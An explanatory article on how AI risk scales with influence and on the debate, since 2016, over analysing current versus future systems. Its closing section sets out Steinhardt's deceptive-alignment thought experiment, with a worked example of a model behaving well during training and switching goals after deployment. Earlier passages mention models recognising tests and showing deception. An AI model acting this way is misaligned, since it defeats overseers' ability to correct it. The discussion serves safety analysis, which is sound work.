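# How AI Risk Grows with Influence, and Whether Safety Analysis Should Look Ahead to Future Systems

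## What risk, influence and forecasting mean in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its central concept is risk, the chance of a harm combined with how bad the harm would be. Part of an algorithm's risk comes from how often it fails and in what way. The rest comes from its influence, or how much it affects the world. Influence depends on how often people use the algorithm, what it has the authority to do, how much people depend on it, and how many of them share one system. It can grow while the algorithm stays the same, so an error rate that causes no concern in a laboratory may matter a great deal when a billion people rely on the product. Since about 2016, researchers and officials have argued over whether safety analysis should concentrate on the systems people already use or look ahead to those they may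 use later.

### Risk and its parts

In its simplest form, risk is probability multiplied by severity. For example, a bank might use an algorithm to estimate how likely loan applicants are to repay, and refuse anyone who scores below a cutoff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for one application in 10,000 the bank refuses someone who would have repaid, and that this mistake costs the person 2,000 dollars because the next lender charges more. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 2,000 dollars, or 20 cents per application. A bank with 1,000 applicants a year would make the mistake about once a decade.

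This average of twenty cents per application could come from scattered 2,000-dollar mistakes, or from a tiny chance that the score fails for everyone at once and ruins the bank. The second case is a tail risk, meaning the risk of an unlikely but extremely bad outcome. People who agree on the average may still disagree about whether the two cases should be treated the same way.

Multiplying probability by severity also gives no hint of what to change. For that, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from industrial safety:

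$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

A hazard is a source of danger, and its term in the formula covers both how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems come within the hazard's reach. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them when they are exposed. In their example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from towns, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

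In the bank's case, the hazard might be that the algorithm scores people with irregular incomes too low. Exposure is then the number of self-employed people who apply. Their vulnerability varies. Someone with savings can spend a month looking for another lender, but someone who needs the money to keep a delivery van on the road may lose their livelihood. The bank could reduce the hazard by retraining the algorithm. Without changing the algorithm, it could reduce exposure by sending applicants with irregular incomes to a loan officer, or reduce vulnerability by offering a quick second look to applicants in urgent need.

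Hendrycks and Mazeika call their equation "notional", and its multiplication signs mean only that the parts interact. As in ordinary multiplication, though, zero exposure means zero risk. A badly flawed score harms no applicant while it stays on a researcher's laptop. Exposure begins with deployment, when a system is put into real use, which can happen well before the public sees it. Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, reported that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. A fault in those agents could affect the company's code and experiments without any product launch.

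Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended version of the equation, which divides the whole by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover from an accident. For the bank, this might be an appeals desk that can reverse a refusal within a week. They then observe that people who lost control of a very capable AI system might have no ability to cope, and infer that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is infinite. That inference relies on arithmetic they have just described as loose. Dividing by zero would make every irreversible harm infinitely risky, even a single road death. It is still reasonable to conclude that an irreversible harm deserves more caution than an equally likely reversible one.

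They also describe the "nines of reliability", a common way to express how dependable a system is. If $p$ is the probability of success, the number of nines is $k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$. The loan score, with one mistake in 10,000, has four nines, and an algorithm that is wrong once in a million uses has six. The measure applies to a single use, so it stays the same whether the bank has ten customers or ten million. It therefore cannot measure risk without some account of influence.

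### The four parts of influence

The number of uses is the easiest part to count. If the bank grows from 1,000 applications a year to a million and the score's error rate stays the same, the expected number of wrongful refusals rises from one a decade to 100 a year. General-purpose AI has already reached a much larger scale. OpenAI's products had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Friar. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, put ChatGPT alone at about 1.2 billion in December. If a billion people each sent one message a week, a fault that appeared once in a million messages would appear about 1,000 times a week.

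Authority to act is what the algorithm can do without a person's approval. Suppose a loan officer at the larger bank reviews every refusal and catches nine in ten of the wrongful ones, so ten applicants a year are still wrongly refused. If the bank then drops the review and refuses loans on the score alone, the number returns to 100, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. If it also freezes existing accounts on the score alone, each mistake does more harm.

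Consumer AI is moving the same way. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots assistants can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. Some checks remain. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television has become cheaper since the user bought it, reads the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only after the user approves. Misreading the policy would do little harm at that point, but the same mistake could do more harm if the assistant had standing permission to spend money, even with an identical underlying model.

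Dependence is harder to see because it shows mostly when something breaks. The bank might be so pleased with its score that it dismisses its loan officers and stops training new ones. The score would cover the same number of applications with the same authority, but if someone found a serious fault in it, the bank would have nobody to assess loans by hand the next day. In the extended equation, the bank's ability to cope would have fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe an extreme form of this dependence, "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important functions that their know-how to govern themselves erodes.

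Measurements of dependence are scarce. In a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that after six months people sent 50 percent more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Growing use often comes before dependence, but these figures don't measure how well people would manage without the product.

Shared use can also make failures correlated, meaning that they happen together because they share a cause. If a hundred banks each have their own scoring algorithm, an applicant wrongly refused by one can probably get a loan from another. If all hundred buy the same score from one vendor, they all make the same mistake, even though the total number of applications and the error rate per application may be the same in both cases. AI companies have good commercial reasons to build this way. One investment in model research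 supports many products, as Friar explained to OpenAI's customers and investors, and those products serve 2.5 million businesses. A flaw in the underlying model can therefore surface in many of them at the same time.

The word "risk" leaves out the good effects of wider use, which brings benefits and exposes faults while there is still time to fix them. OpenAI released Dots in September 2026 to subscribers on a $100 monthly plan and, by Forlini's account, worked with them on the product before extending it to the $20 plan in December. A staged release like this provides information while limiting exposure. It works best for faults that are common enough for a small group to encounter.

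### What a forecast is

A risk estimate applies to the influence an algorithm has at the time. Any statement about next year's risk therefore includes a forecast, which is a claim about the future that is specific enough to turn out wrong, usually because it includes a date or a probability. Forecasts may cover how many people will use AI and for what, what future models will be able to do, or how much harm will follow, and the evidence gets thinner in that order. Forecasts of use can draw on counts. ChatGPT, for example, had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Faisal reported 1.2 billion nine months later. Forecasts of ability can draw on test results and expert opinion, but forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened have no past cases to draw on.

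The White House reviewed methods for forecasting AI progress in an October 2016 report on the future of AI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces the relevant passages. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI more capable than people.) Officials suggested surveying experts repeatedly, running forecasting tournaments in which participants stake money, and following trends in publications and patents. In one survey they cited, 80 percent of AI researchers expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, and half thought it at least 50 percent likely by 2040. The officials endorsed what they described as a consensus among private-sector experts that such AI was at least decades away. Both statements can be true, but a reader who hears only "decades" would miss the considerable chance of an earlier arrival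 that the survey answers leave room for.

### The dispute of 2016

That report came at the end of a year in which the dispute over whether safety analysis should look ahead to future systems became public. In May, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on the benefits and risks of AI. The University of Washington hosted the first on 24 May, with government officials, lawyers and computer scientists on its panels (Tech Policy Lab, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). A workshop in June covered safety and control. The AI Now Institute, which grew out of a symposium in the same initiative, describes the four workshops as exploring the impact of AI "in the near-term".

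In *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, Conn (2016) recalled watching all four events and noticing how often researchers insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Yet when the same researchers discussed their own work, they raised control, transparency and bias, which Conn thought would matter just as much for advanced systems. This is the impression of one listener, who worked for an organisation already worried about the long term.

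Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known statement of the short-term view. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Ng did not object to committees studying the matter, but he did not want to sit on one. He was more concerned that AI would take people's jobs within a couple of years.

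The remark was already about a year old. Ng gave reasons in a fuller version, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had by then processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Ng also said that malevolent AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, and did not know how to work on it productively. Conn replied that if people could solve overpopulation now, they might as well do so before it reached Mars. This addresses the claim that the danger is distant, but does little to address the claim that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The second claim is stronger, because researchers can have nothing to test even when a problem is close.

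Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and had then just joined OpenAI, answered that second claim in the interview that Conn introduced. He told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that AI systems were advancing quickly and that the stakes rose as they became more powerful. One modest example was a speech recogniser that does very well on unaccented American speech but can do terribly on accented or noisy recordings, so its error rate may climb as new groups start to use it. Another was systems that control physical equipment, such as a data centre's power supply, which have more ways to go wrong than systems that label pictures.

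Amodei nevertheless wanted researchers to focus, for the time being, on systems that existed or would probably be built within a few years, because they could learn from feedback. A researcher can guess at a fault in an existing system, test for it, find that the guess was half right and try again. Amodei had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda based on this approach, and thought that the extreme scenarios were largely the same problems in a system more powerful than its makers. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term risk who had spoken at the first White House workshop, praised the paper. Amodei thought that people like Etzioni had been put off mostly by the vagueness of the earlier warnings.

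Government policy ended up close to the short-term side. The White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It did recommend some research on longer-term capabilities. In remarks that MIRI quotes alongside the report, President Obama said it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, so that a later generation could respond.

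### Three positions and what divides them

These exchanges contain three positions on what safety analysts should do. The first is that they should study the systems in use, because only those systems' failures can be observed and tested. The second is that they should study systems that do not exist yet, because some safeguards take so long to prepare that work must start before the danger is visible. The third is that they should set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer or regulator has agreed beforehand to strengthen the safeguards, so that nobody has to predict when systems will reach them. A person can hold parts of more than one position. Amodei's in 2016 drew mainly on the first but also looked a few years ahead, as the second recommends, and Obama's combined present concerns with an early, informal version of the third.

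Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how fast risk rises as influence grows and how well anyone can forecast progress. On the first question, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence warned, in a submission to the White House that MIRI reproduces, that autonomous systems could make decisions faster and on a broader scale than people could monitor. If so, a study of a system at today's scale will go out of date quickly. On the second, Obama hoped that people would see general intelligence coming, which depends on there being early signs and on somebody having chosen the right benchmarks to watch.

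Another question is whether anyone can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote in the same collection that officials should avoid alarming language unless the risk can be quantified. People who want to look ahead can answer that the lack of an estimate doesn't mean the risk is low, but they then need to explain how to reason without one.

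Even if everyone agreed that the probability was small and uncertain, they would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and how soon. The White House officials thought they could avoid that choice because the same policies would work in either case. That is true only if the safeguards against today's harms would also be enough for a more dangerous system, or if there will be time to build any others it needs after a warning.

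## The case for analysing the systems in use today

The people who make this case now rarely dismiss the future as Ng did with his remark about overpopulation on Mars. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are real and want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". But they see the issue at stake as "whether we choose to govern the systems we are already building". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they regard as both normal and transformative. They want far more study of how people use AI, and think that society can prepare for later systems without predicting them in detail.

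### Harms that someone can count and answer for

A system in use leaves records that investigators can examine. They can check whether applicants refused by a bank's algorithm later repaid loans elsewhere, see whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group, and take the result to the bank or its regulator. AlgorithmWatch, which works in much this way, studied language models' safeguards against election misinformation around recent German and Swiss elections, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. Such findings show what is wrong, who is affected and which companies could fix it.

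Laboratory tests can miss faults of this kind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, researchers found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. The medical study better supports watching systems in use, because researchers found the fault in the warmer models with a well-designed experiment that they could have run before any release.

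When people can trace a harm to a company, the company also has a reason to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Regulators have been slow to act, and after years of use researchers still dispute how much harm the recommendation algorithms cause, because damage to a friendship or an election is much harder to trace to an algorithm than a crash is to a car.

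### Claims that nobody can check yet

In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", by which they mean that its true size may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true size of the misalignment risk depends on untested assumptions about how people will build and use advanced AI.

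Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that an organisation would give great power to a system that takes instructions too literally. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This is persuasive for obvious faults, but a system that behaved well only while people were checking would pass the early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. Bengio and colleagues, however, report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

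Vague terms make claims about the future even harder to check. Many of these claims concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites researchers who dispute the scientific standing of such claims, and others who dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality behind them. Forecasters can make a claim more precise, but the precise version may no longer address the original concern. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 percent chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that passing exams does not show that an AI can replace a professional. They also distrust probability estimates of an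 AI catastrophe. Loi and colleagues add that surveys of AI scientists can make personal judgments look like measured frequencies.

This is the background to calls for evidence-based AI policy. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors defended a similar standard the same year. Their central condition was that risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy", as quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which criticises the approach. Bommasani's group also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. For example, restricting a chatbot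 achieves little if a would-be poisoner can find the same recipe in a library.

The standard is reasonable for costly rules that are hard to reverse, though a lack of evidence does not show that future systems will be safe.

### Attention and money

Loi and colleagues argue that speculation also harms people, because it draws resources away from those whom AI harms now. They mean people who suffer algorithmic discrimination, workers who train AI systems, and communities where companies are building data centres. They report that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has meanwhile directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

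Loi and colleagues blame a form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, if an action has even a 1 percent chance of affecting a virtually endless line of future generations, multiplying that chance by the number of people affected gives a total that outweighs any benefit limited to people alive today. Anyone who accepts this calculation will always rank a violation of a loan applicant's rights below a speculative chance of extinction. Loi and colleagues object that rights are not quantities that can be weighed this way, and that the calculation rests on an unstated moral choice.

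They also think AI companies find the focus on extinction convenient, because a company can pay for research on superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at most mental tasks) and look responsible without changing its current products. The company's profits would continue unless the AI escaped control, in which case profits would no longer matter.

The 336 million dollars shows what one funder thought worth supporting, but showing that people harmed today lost out would also require knowing where the money would otherwise have gone. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory inform each other, but they think the longtermist method prevents this in practice. They also suggest that neglecting present harms could make a distant catastrophe more likely, if rights violations weaken democracy and leave it unable to coordinate against larger threats.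 They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, but offer no measurements.

### Why there may be time to respond

These arguments would be much weaker if a new model could transform society within months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it could not, because inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products are separate steps, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

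Progress is even slower when mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because their developers could not safely expand road trials as quickly.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. ChatGPT alone has since passed that number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a chatbot costs much less to try than a computer did, and that counting users ignores how many hours they spend with it. As of April 2025, they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it. This matters for safety because a system's influence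 depends on its authority as well as its number of users.

AI can be adopted slowly even if its capabilities improve quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect rapid improvement to continue and take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They sort opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the laboratory. Some people expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles, while others want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues hold the neglected position of taking both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, they accept that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will still take years, and they ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

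They are also testing how close AI is to automating research. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced from open-ended research, although AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and the results could give an early warning if they are wrong.

The claim that there is time is itself a forecast about systems that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as partly a prediction, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they said they would write less about AI's present effects and more about the medium term. So this argument for studying current systems depends partly on foresight, which the other arguments assume is unreliable.

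It also has exceptions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. AI companies also already use agents for research, and a fault in those agents could do damage before most hospitals or banks had changed how they work.

### Resilience

For harms that might arrive quickly, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For example, a hospital that expects AI-assisted cyberattacks can make break-ins less likely by requiring a second proof of identity at login. Dividing its network into separate parts lets it shut down an infected part and keep the wards running. Offline backups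 let it restore patients' records without paying a ransom, and reporting the attack to the authorities helps other hospitals fix the same weakness.

Kapoor and Narayanan also propose paying outsiders to report security flaws in many more kinds of organisation, and having experts use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before criminals do. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. In the hazard equation, these measures mainly reduce vulnerability and increase the ability to cope. They help whether or not an attacker uses AI, so nobody has to predict when a model will reach a particular ability.

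They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They expect such limits to delay the spread of powerful AI by a few months at most, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A short delay could give defenders time to prepare. But a government that relied on secrecy alone would have no other protection after a single leak, or after a discovery that made powerful models cheap to train.

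Some resilience measures have their own risks. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases because they give defenders good tools, but admit that the same releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

There is also little evidence for the approach as a whole. Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether resilience measures work against AI-related harms. The best precedent is computer security, where better software and faster repairs eventually brought internet worms under control. But by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites before that happened. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's site, Narayanan judged that preparation for catastrophic risks was "on track". The 2026 essay is more pessimistic about governments, which have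 underinvested in resilience because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies.

### The evidence dilemma

The main objection to this position is that waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late to protect society. Bengio and colleagues call the problem the "evidence dilemma", because policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm. The best AI systems improve from month to month, but major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Developers also do not have to share everything they know about their systems, so outsiders may be waiting for evidence that developers already have.

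Casper and colleagues add that the available evidence is biased towards harms that have already happened and are easy to measure. For instance, developers can train a language model to stop making openly prejudiced statements while subtler prejudice remains in how it describes people. An accurate safety record can also be a poor guide to future risk. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before it exploded on its next launch, in 1986.

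Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation, and they criticise five of Bommasani's co-authors for not disclosing industry affiliations. Those ties are a good reason to examine their argument closely, but they don't refute it. Casper and colleagues themselves regard evidence as irreplaceable.

Evidence can also go out of date quickly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) gives an example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every few months, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that this growth was about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that such trends measure what AI can do, not its effect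 on society. That answer is much weaker for cyberattacks, where a new ability can do harm almost at once.

Proponents of this position reply that governments should actively gather evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, by requiring reports of serious failures, protecting whistleblowers and independent researchers, and funding studies of how attackers use AI in practice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also respond to the dilemma by proposing mechanisms for generating evidence. Casper and colleagues similarly list 15 goals for "evidence-seeking" policy and argue that the lack of evidence is a reason to adopt such rules now.

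People still disagree about whether governments should restrict AI before it causes harm, for example by blocking the release of a model. Kapoor and Narayanan would require a strong justification, since the burden falls on companies and users who have done nothing wrong. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. The case is a fair warning about acting too early, but the mistake was reversible. Reporting rules and gradual correction work best when small failures come before large ones. If people could not recover from the first serious failure, a report of it would come too late, and they would have to rely on whatever defences they had already built.

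## The case for analysing systems that do not exist yet

The main reason to study AI systems before they exist is that some defences take years to build. The bank that dismissed its loan officers because its scoring algorithm worked so well might, hypothetically, need three years to train new ones but could expect only one year's notice before the score became unusable. To have them ready in time, it would have to start training two years before the notice arrived, when nothing seemed wrong.

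Let $L$ be the time a safeguard takes to prepare, and let $W$ be the time between the first clear warning and the danger. If $L$ is longer than $W$, people who wait for the warning before starting will have the safeguard ready $L - W$ too late. They also have to allow for the danger arriving early. Suppose the bank's safeguard takes three years to prepare, and the bank sees a 10 percent chance that the score will fail within that time. It then runs a 10 percent risk of being too late even if it starts today, however distant the most likely date of failure is.

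Work on AI safety may need a long lead time. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Engineers designed the internet as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have still not made it secure. People also need time to find the faults in proposed solutions. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns how many colours a map needs, a century before mathematicians found a correct one. His proof passed peer review and stood for years before anyone noticed the flaw.

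The 75 percent figure applies only loosely to AI, because companies train new models often and can reconsider early decisions each time. Kempe's proof is the better comparison, because treating the search for a subtle flaw as urgent does not make it much faster.

The argument also assumes that useful work is possible now, which Ng doubted in 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answers with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. On this view, anyone who prefers to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when to begin. The request for a schedule is fair, but the comparison makes the case for acting early look stronger than it is, because the astronomers can see the ship and know when it will land.

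### Why no agreed alarm may sound

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, argues that people who wait for a clear sign that advanced AI is close will not get one that everyone recognises. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

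Yudkowsky concludes that people in the smoky room were afraid of looking foolish. Most fire alarms are false, so a person who sees smoke seeping under a door has better evidence of a fire than one who only hears the bell. But everyone hears the bell and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Progress in AI is an ambiguous warning sign. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers could conclude that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. Both were partly true, and a sceptic can say of any later achievement that the task was easier than expected. The public cannot rely on experts to settle the question either. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not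 sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky also thinks that experts judge how far off future systems are by how hard their own work feels. It will always feel hard, even as their tools improve, because companies pay them to do what is barely possible. When he asked how long it took before one graduate student could match in a week the best that the whole field had done with neural networks, the most common answer was five years.

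Some scientists said they would worry once an AI seemed intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky expected that to happen only after general AI had arrived, leaving no time to prepare. After ChatGPT's release, one reader of his essay asked whether it met the test. People still disagree, as Yudkowsky predicted, but this doesn't fit his expectation that intelligent conversation would come only at the very end.

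The essay is less useful as evidence that danger is near. Wright and Fermi are memorable because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky grants that people who said "fifty years" were often right. If the signs reveal so little about timing, they support an early date no more than a late one. It does follow that waiting for general agreement is a bad plan. The essay closes with the choice to "act despite that, or not act" (quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017).

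One reader also objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them, so society might train itself to respond to a signal chosen in advance. Oren Etzioni has proposed such signals and calls them canaries, after the birds that warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that canaries are enough only if they appear well before general AI arrives. In the terms used above, $W$ still has to be longer than $L$.

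### Why larger systems may behave differently

Analysing the safety of future systems early requires some idea of what they will be like. In the essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that extending present trends will often fail to predict this, because increases in scale can produce new kinds of behaviour.

Machine translation is one of his examples. Warren Weaver proposed a statistical approach in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical model only in 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences, which would have been difficult to use before the 1980s. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Cheaper storage let researchers replace hand-written rules with learning from examples. Nobody could have predicted this change by measuring how fast the old rule-based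 programs improved.

A single network can also change abruptly during training. In 2021 researchers trained networks on small sets of logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 steps the networks got every training example right and nearly every new one wrong. At around 100,000 steps their accuracy on new problems suddenly rose, and by a million steps it was close to perfect. An observer who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the networks could only memorise. Researchers dispute how common such jumps are in large models, and Steinhardt admits that his list of examples may be affected by selection bias.

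In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt suggests predicting future systems from several "anchors", or classes of similar things. One anchor is current AI systems, which researchers can measure but which lack the abilities that have yet to emerge. Another is humans, since future systems will presumably gain abilities that people have and today's models lack. However, an analyst using this anchor may also assume that future systems will have human motives and limits. The third is the ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that always finds the best way to achieve its objective. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, an AI told to make paperclips turns the planet into paperclip factories. Thought experiments like this can reveal problems that have no precedent, but they leave out nearly everything that researchers know about real neural networks.

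In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns weights to the comparisons he uses to think about future AI. He gives current systems 4, complex systems such as ecosystems and organisations 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He considers it indefensible to favour either current systems or thought experiments over the other by five to one. A reader replied that the weights mean little without a particular question, because future AI may resemble people in some ways and differ from them in others. The reader is right about the numbers, which have no record of successful forecasts behind them. Steinhardt's broader advice to use several imperfect comparisons together does not depend on them.

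### A thought experiment about deception

*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through a case called deceptive alignment. Developers train a model to maximise a reward they have chosen, $R_{\text{dev}}$. Steinhardt asks what would happen if the model were already a perfect optimiser of some other reward, $R_{\text{own}}$, and could take account of how training would change it. At step $t$ it would choose its actions to maximise

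$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, R_{\text{own}}(a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. During training, the developers score each action by $R_{\text{dev}}$ and adjust the model towards actions that score better, but they stop adjusting it after deployment.

As an invented example, suppose training lasts ten steps and deployment lasts a thousand. Under $R_{\text{own}}$, the model's preferred action earns 1 per step and the action the developers want earns 0. Suppose also that if the model takes its preferred action from the start, training corrects it after three steps and it earns nothing more. If it instead does what the developers want throughout training, there is nothing to correct, and it can earn 1 at every step of deployment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, pursuing its own reward immediately is worth about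 3 and waiting is worth about 90, so a perfect optimiser would behave well in training and switch afterwards. This deception depends entirely on long-term planning, because with $\gamma = 0.5$ the values are 1.75 and 0.002 and waiting doesn't pay.

Steinhardt at first found the story "pretty crazy and implausible", because models in 2022 were bad at planning and at understanding their own training. He later discounted that reaction, since both abilities are useful for many tasks and might emerge with scale. This was sensible, because AI agents now carry out long tasks and models more often recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues found.

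Steinhardt had other doubts about the story. A model that had learned the intended goal would score just as well in training, so a high score alone is no reason to expect a deceptive one. Goals are also usually simpler to learn than behaviour, so a model might represent the developers' goal well before it could plan a long deception. And most agents, including people, don't maximise any explicit reward. Steinhardt expected something like the story, but with many details different. He became more interested in supervising how a model reaches an answer, as well as the answer itself.

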